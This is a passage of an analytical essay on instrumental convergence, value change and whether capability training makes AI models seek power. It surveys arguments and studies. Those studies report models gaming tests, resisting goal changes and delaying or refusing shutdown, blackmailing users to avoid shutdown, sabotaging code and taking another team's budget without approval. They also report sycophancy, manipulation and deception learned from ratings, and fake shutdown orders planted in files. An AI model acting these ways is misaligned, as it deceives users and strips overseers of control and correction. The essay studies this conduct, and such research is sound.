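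Another commenter suggested improving ChatGPT by giving it coding and mathematics problems and scoring its answers for correctness. Developers later trained reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 in much this way, and the strongest models now exceed the best people at some tasks, including parts of mathematics. Search has therefore remained relevant, as tailcalled expected. But these models combine imitation with training on scored answers, so their results don't show whether imitation alone would have stalled.

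### Values that change with understanding

The argument so far has treated an agent's final goal as fixed while the agent gets better at reaching it. In her 2024 obliqueness thesis, Jessica Taylor denies that minds divide neatly into beliefs that improve and values that stay fixed. Taylor rejects a strong form of orthogonality, on which giving an intelligent agent a particular goal adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Taylor also rejects the opposite view, that final goals converge as intelligence grows. On the oblique view, values change with intelligence but don't have to converge.

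One of Taylor's arguments is that the same behaviour fits many combinations of beliefs and values. An ideal agent chooses the action a with the highest expected value:

V(a) = Σ P(w) U(a, w)

Here P(w) is the probability of a possible world w, U(a, w) is how good action a would be in that world, and the sum runs over all the worlds. If you double the probability of some worlds relative to the others and halve the value of every action in them, the ranking of actions stays the same.

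Suppose Ann thinks the chance of rain is one in two. She would lose 6 points by getting wet and 2 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day, so her expected loss is 3 points without the umbrella and 1 point with it. Ben thinks the chance of rain is two in three, but he would lose only 3 points by getting wet. His expected losses are 2 points and two-thirds of a point, so he also takes the umbrella. Ben's odds of rain are twice Ann's, and if he minds everything that happens in rain half as much as she does and their values are otherwise the same, they will agree on every such choice. If behaviour can't show whether two agents differ in their beliefs and values, and becoming more intelligent changes an agent's beliefs, it is hard to say that its values stayed the same.

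Taylor considers this one of the weaker arguments, and it does have a gap, because a program could store its probabilities in one file and its values in another, where anyone could read them separately. Taylor doubts that realistic minds have this structure, and human brains don't seem to.

The argument from changing concepts is stronger. People can state a goal only in terms of things they believe exist. Suppose someone's final goal is to please the spirit of a river, and then they learn hydrology. They might take up conservation, honour their ancestors' customs, or lose interest. Nothing in hydrology determines which of these is the same goal as before. Taylor thinks something similar would happen to an agent that wanted paperclips, because "paperclip" seems a natural concept at about the human level of understanding but less natural as the understanding of physics deepens. Taylor knows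 of no satisfactory general method for translating old values into new concepts, but would reconsider this argument if someone found one.

Adding this to tailcalled's argument requires the further premise that solving common subtasks changes the goals they serve. Understanding the physical world is clearly a common subtask. If gaining that understanding also changes the agent's final goal, competence is not a neutral toolkit that an agent can carry from one goal to another, which weakens the post's reason for accepting orthogonality. The rest of the post still holds, because agents with shifting goals can still share means. But directing an AI's power towards what people want becomes harder if the AI's understanding of what they want keeps changing.

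How much harder this becomes depends on how far values move, and nobody has a good way to measure that. Taylor roughly guessed that values lie 3 degrees from complete convergence, but admitted it was unclear what the number measured. One commenter guessed 60 degrees.

### Means that become ends

The writer Nick Land goes further than Taylor and holds that the change has a direction. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) restates Land's view and separates its more modest claims from the rest. It grants that very intelligent minds need not be kind and that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible. But it denies that we should expect an intelligence that keeps examining and improving itself to keep some trivial goal left over from training.

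Intelligence helps a creature adapt to almost any environment, while a claw is useful only in some. According to the argument, agents that value intelligence and future options for their own sake should therefore tend to outcompete agents that value them only as a means to making paperclips. A paperclip maximiser is at a disadvantage because it has to keep redefining "paperclip" as its understanding of physics changes, and has to resist changes to itself that would make it more effective but less devoted to paperclips. Over many rounds of selection, "what begin as means" are supposed to "harden into ends".

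Tailcalled's 2022 post argues that agents with different goals will use the same means. Land's view needs the further claim that agents wanting those means for their own sake do better than agents that merely use them.

Even a small difference could matter. Suppose two equally large AI systems reinvest everything they have, but one is a paperclip maximiser that loses 1% of its size to translation work in every round. After 70 rounds its rival is twice as large, and after 700 it is more than a thousand times as large. If the translation work uses no resources, the two stay level. And if the paperclip maximiser can shut its rival down in round ten, the rival's lead has little time to grow.

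The essay treats this last possibility as the crux. It answers that a winner would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and watch for threats it can't fully model, so it would still need intelligence. That seems right, but it shows only that the winner would need intelligence as a means. With no rivals left, it is much less clear what would penalize it for also wanting paperclips.

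Selection doesn't always favour intelligence either. One commenter pointed out that ants thrive because they fit their surroundings, and that swarms of simple, fast-copying programs might beat a few very clever ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. That may be true of ants, but it doesn't obviously apply to programs that copy themselves in seconds and take useful mechanisms from their competitors.

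Human history provides some evidence for Land's view. Curiosity presumably helped people's ancestors to survive, and people now build particle colliders to satisfy it. Misers come to love money that they once valued only for its usefulness. But people have also kept their taste for sugar through several thousand years of civilisation, so means can become ends without replacing the original ends.

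The theory of instrumental convergence also presents an obstacle. Keeping the same final goals is one of Bostrom's five convergent means, so a capable agent should have both a reason to prevent its means from taking over and some ability to do so. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes that the agent has such a reason. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal has not failed to take a means its rationality required, presumably because it no longer has the goal that the means would have served. One could answer that the agent still has the old goal while it is deciding whether to change. But even if the paper's argument succeeds, it shows only that rational agents are permitted to change their goals, and Land needs competition to push the changes towards intelligence.

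None of this makes alignment unnecessary. A commenter argued to Taylor that if mature superintelligences can end up with different values, and people could accept only some of those values as their own, alignment matters as much as ever. Taylor disagreed that it matters as much, arguing that people would have less influence than they hope and that any human values that survived would be translations of the originals. That is a good reason to expect alignment to be harder and its results less exact. But if a mind's final values depend even partly on where it starts, people still have reason to care which goals they give it.

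Land's view is a more serious threat to this reply, because if every mature mind ended up wanting only more intelligence, its starting goals would not matter in the end. They could still greatly affect anyone alive before then. The end would not be safe either, and the 2026 essay does not claim that such minds would care about humans or that humans would survive.

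## Whether training for capability makes models seek power

In September 2023 a LessWrong user asked why AI labs couldn't train the harmful kinds of instrumental convergence out of their language models. The user had polled about 400 people, and about a quarter said instrumental convergence would become a big problem for the labs within two years. One answer was just the title of tailcalled's 2022 post, which implies that training away instrumental convergence would also remove the intelligence. But this was qualified with the point that language models get their abilities by mimicking people, who have presumably already done the convergent things, so it is unclear what bad instrumental convergence would look like in such a model.

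Others replied that the danger came from reinforcement learning on real tasks. For example, a simulated robot claw trained on human ratings learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it seemed to be grasping the ball. Another respondent doubted that further training changes much below the surface, since users kept finding "jailbreaks", prompts that bring back behaviour the training was supposed to remove.

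### Training on human ratings

Once a language model can continue text, developers often train it on ratings. People compare two answers, and the training makes the preferred one more likely. In June 2024 tailcalled argued that many people on LessWrong misjudged this method. It does reward answers that look better than they are, but it doesn't reward misaligned power-seeking. In simplified form, the training looks for

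Π* = argmax E[Uᵣ(ω)], with ω drawn from r(π)

Here r is a rater, π is an answer from the model, and Uᵣ measures how much the rater likes an outcome ω. The outcomes come from r(π), which is what the rater expects to happen if someone follows the answer. This formula averages over what the rater expects, unlike the 2022 formula for an ideal agent, which uses what really happens.

Suppose a rater is comparing two savings tips only by reading them. One looks as if it would earn £100 and really would, while the other looks as if it would earn £300 but would lose everything. The rater will prefer the second, which only has to be misleading until the rater chooses, and the training will reinforce it.

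A complicated scheme for gaining power is much harder to learn this way. If it takes ten correct choices in a row with ten options each, a model will find it by chance about once in ten billion tries, so training has to reward partial progress. According to tailcalled, people can do that only if they recognise what the model is doing, and they don't reward a bid for power when they recognise one.

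Commenters objected that labs usually train a second model to imitate the raters and then use its scores, which may be wrong in ways no human rater would be. tailcalled thought this strengthened the argument, because it puts another judgement between the AI and the real results. Commenters also objected that an AI might seize power on its first attempt, before anyone could give it a low rating. tailcalled considered this most likely if some other method, such as having the AI play against itself, had already produced the power-seeking and the ratings failed to remove it. tailcalled also conceded that the argument would no longer rule out misaligned power-seeking if models began to get more of their abilities from "real agency".

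The half of the argument about deceptive answers has since gained formal support. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* analyses why training on ratings makes models agree with users who are wrong. The direction of the change depends on the covariance, in the model before this training, between agreeing with the user and getting a high reward. If a share p of the answers agree, that covariance is

p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for not agreeing)

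If half the answers agree and earn 0.6 on average, while the rest earn 0.4, the result is positive, at 0.05. Training therefore pushes the model towards agreement, even if the raters never meant to reward flattery.

The other half looks less secure when the rater is also the user. *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User\* Feedback* describes experiments in which training on feedback from users, rather than hired annotators, reliably produced manipulation and deception. The 2022 post counted social manipulation as a "dark" form of power-seeking. Manipulating one user for a good rating is far from taking over a company, but the distinction between looking good and gaining influence is less clear than the 2024 argument requires.

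### Training on answers a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the rater with a program, which compares a maths answer with the known one or runs tests on the model's code. Training tries to raise

J(θ) = E[f(y, y*)]

where θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the network, y is the model's answer, y* is the reference answer and f is the checker. A solution that merely looks right now earns nothing, unless it fools the checker.

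This is closer to "real agency", because the model learns from what works rather than from what a reader finds convincing. But it only partly tests tailcalled's worry. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) points out that getting a sum right gives a model little direct reason to acquire resources, deceive anyone or avoid shutdown.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is more worried. In *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment* he argues that training on human approval produces flattery, while training on automatic checkers produces the misalignment of a "literal genie", which grants the wish as worded by any available means. If seizing resources makes a model more likely to pass the check, the training will reinforce it. He cites recent incidents in which models cheated aggressively and illegally, including one that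 involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

But Byrnes also thinks that imitation still supplies most of what language models can do. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, he imagines a task where imitation raises the chance of success from one in 10¹⁰⁰ to one in a thousand, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. Measured in bits, or doublings of the probability, imitation contributed about 322 and reinforcement learning about 10, though the model isn't usable without those last 10. On this view, imitation also gives models a roughly human character, including vices, and reinforcement learning gradually weakens the nicer parts of it.

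A commenter objected that counting bits is a poor way to judge danger. A fact such as which pastry a bakery is known for takes up information but hardly matters, while a model's goals might take up very little and matter enormously. Byrnes broadly agreed, though he thought goals come partly from imitation too. The small share of reinforcement learning did not reassure him, because if a relatively small amount already causes obvious problems, more is likely to cause worse ones.

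### One model at sixteen stages

Alparslan and colleagues looked for the effect directly by testing one model at sixteen points in its training. They used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios that Yufei He and colleagues published in 2025 to test whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The scenarios cover six kinds of behaviour: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, strategically appearing aligned, and deception. The model writes an answer to each scenario, and a second model scores the answer from 0 to 1. An answer that scores at least 0.5 counts as instrumental.

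The model they tested, OLMo-3-7B-Think, has openly published intermediate versions. Its developers first trained it on worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on answers that a program could check. These are some of the results:

| Stage | Instrumental answers out of 76 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| After worked examples | 19 | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After preference pairs | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
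| Checked answers, step 50 | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–50.0% |
| Step 175 | 26 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% |
| Step 200 | 35 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Step 275 | 29 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Step 800 | 17 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final version | 9 | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe a rise during preference training and early reinforcement learning, followed by a fall. The rise during reinforcement learning is not very convincing, because it consists of a single peak at step 200, six answers above the level after preference training. Most of the increase came before training used any automatic checker.

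That earlier increase could be awkward for tailcalled, who had argued that preference training favours deception and not power-seeking. But several of the six categories are about deception, and Alparslan and colleagues don't break the rates down by category. If the ten extra answers were all deceptive ones, the result would be just what tailcalled predicted. (The preference pairs don't have to come from human raters either, so this isn't a clean test of the claim.)

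The fall is better supported. Between the first stage and the last, 13 answers stopped counting as instrumental and 3 started to. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The share of instrumental answers also fell in a larger model from the same family, with 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, from 35.5% after training on worked examples to 22.4% in the final version. The larger model's share was higher than the smaller model's at both stages, though the intervals overlap.

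The scoring is less reliable than the percentages suggest. A second judge model agreed with the first on 69% of answers on average, and on only 55% at step 200. Agreement reached 88% for the final version, but high agreement is expected when almost no answers count as instrumental. Two judges who each flagged a random 12% of answers would agree 79% of the time. Alparslan and colleagues also cut every answer off at 1,024 tokens (word fragments). If later training made the model reason for longer before settling on a plan, some instrumental plans may have come after the cutoff.

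The 2022 post is about skill at getting power, whereas InstrumentalEval measures how often a model expresses willingness to behave in these six ways, so even a well-established fall would not refute the post. The fall does count against the claim that the tendency must rise with capability, assuming the training achieved its purpose of making the model better at maths and code.

Hoscilowicz (2026, *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*) tested several versions of Qwen3, a family of openly available models, on the same scenarios, adding a short instruction at the end of each prompt. One instruction favoured finishing the objective without interruption and keeping control of the necessary resources. The other required transparency and compliance with human overrides. In the 30-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions, the rate was 81.7% with the first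 instruction and 2.8% with the second.

A few words of instruction changed the rate of instrumental answers by 79 points, which would be hard to explain if the model had a fixed inner drive. The results fit better with a model that has the relevant ideas available and uses them when asked. However, Hoscilowicz gives rates only under the two instructions, so it's unclear what the model would do without either one. Versions that hadn't learned to follow instructions were also harder to restrain. The larger one still gave instrumental answers a quarter of the time when told not to.

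Larger trained models did slightly better than smaller ones under the restraining instruction, with rates of 2.8% against 4.2% for the ordinary versions and 4.2% against 9.9% for those trained to reason at length. The first gap is about one answer, and Hoscilowicz warns against drawing conclusions from differences of a few percentage points. The main result both supports and weakens tailcalled's hope of directing power, because whoever writes the instruction directs it, and anyone can write the instruction for an openly available model.

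### What agents do when they can act

Writing about evading shutdown is different from doing it, so tests of agents with real tools are more informative. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments from the year before in which models would blackmail a user to avoid shutdown, and adds new case studies in which agents sabotaged code and assisted fraud. Case studies like these show that a model can behave badly in some situation, but not how often it would.

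Models seem to seek power rarely when they do ordinary system administration. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven leading models on a total of 2,800 tasks on simulated Linux machines. For example, an agent might have to create a read-only account for an auditor, and judges would check whether it also gave itself extra privileges. Some agents were warned that they would be terminated if they passed fewer than 70% of their tests. After correction for the judges' false positives, each model's rate of power-seeking was between 0 and about 5%. When the researchers told agents to seek power, the judges caught every case.

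Their definition covers only power beyond what the task needs. An agent that earns money because its job is to earn money would score zero, so the low rates say nothing against tailcalled's view that people want some power-seeking. Azarm and colleagues also found that agents more often gamed the tests or resisted changes to their goals, and they counted neither as power-seeking. But the resistance, at least, is on Bostrom's list of convergent means. (It is also possible that the agents were just sticking to the instruction they got first.)

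*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested shutdown on a larger scale. It inserted requests to stop into records of agents at work 63,000 times and looked at what each of seven models proposed to do next. The agents could check a digital signature to see whether a request really came from their operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one coding benchmark, 3.6% on another and 1.4% on recorded sessions with software developers. Qwen 3.8 27B, a fairly small open model, had the highest failure rate, at 11.7%. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol stayed at or below 0.3% throughout, so here too the more capable systems did not fail to comply more often.

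Without the signature check, Fable 5's rate on the second benchmark went from 0 to 23%. This is less alarming than it looks, because anybody might have written the request. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown orders in files that the agents had to read, Fable 5 obeyed 1 of 32, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26. Some refusals are harder to excuse. In one test, the model Kimi K3 confirmed that a request was genuine but still put off stopping, because it had finished a fix and not yet submitted it. Bostrom's reason for survival applies here on a very small scale, since an agent that stops now can't submit its work.

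None of this shows whether agents break rules because breaking them is useful. In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko tested this by varying how useful it was to break the rules. They gave ten models seven office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut that usually broke the rules, such as taking another team's budget without approval. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

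Telling the agents that the task was critical made no difference. Blocking the official procedure raised the count from 4 to 37 out of 210. When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents took it 7.6 percentage points less often if it was useless, so usefulness seems to drive some of this behaviour. But in most cases the agents had tried the official procedure first, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of planning against the user.

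When the official procedure was blocked and the budget was 500 credits short, the model GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Tailcalled's trade-off is real in that situation, since the agent that followed the rules was less useful, at least for finishing the task. When the procedure was open, though, agents completed 98.9% of the tasks, nearly always by following it. For several tasks, the procedure included asking for more time, money or computing power. Asking is also a way of seeking resources, but it lets someone else decide whether to grant them.
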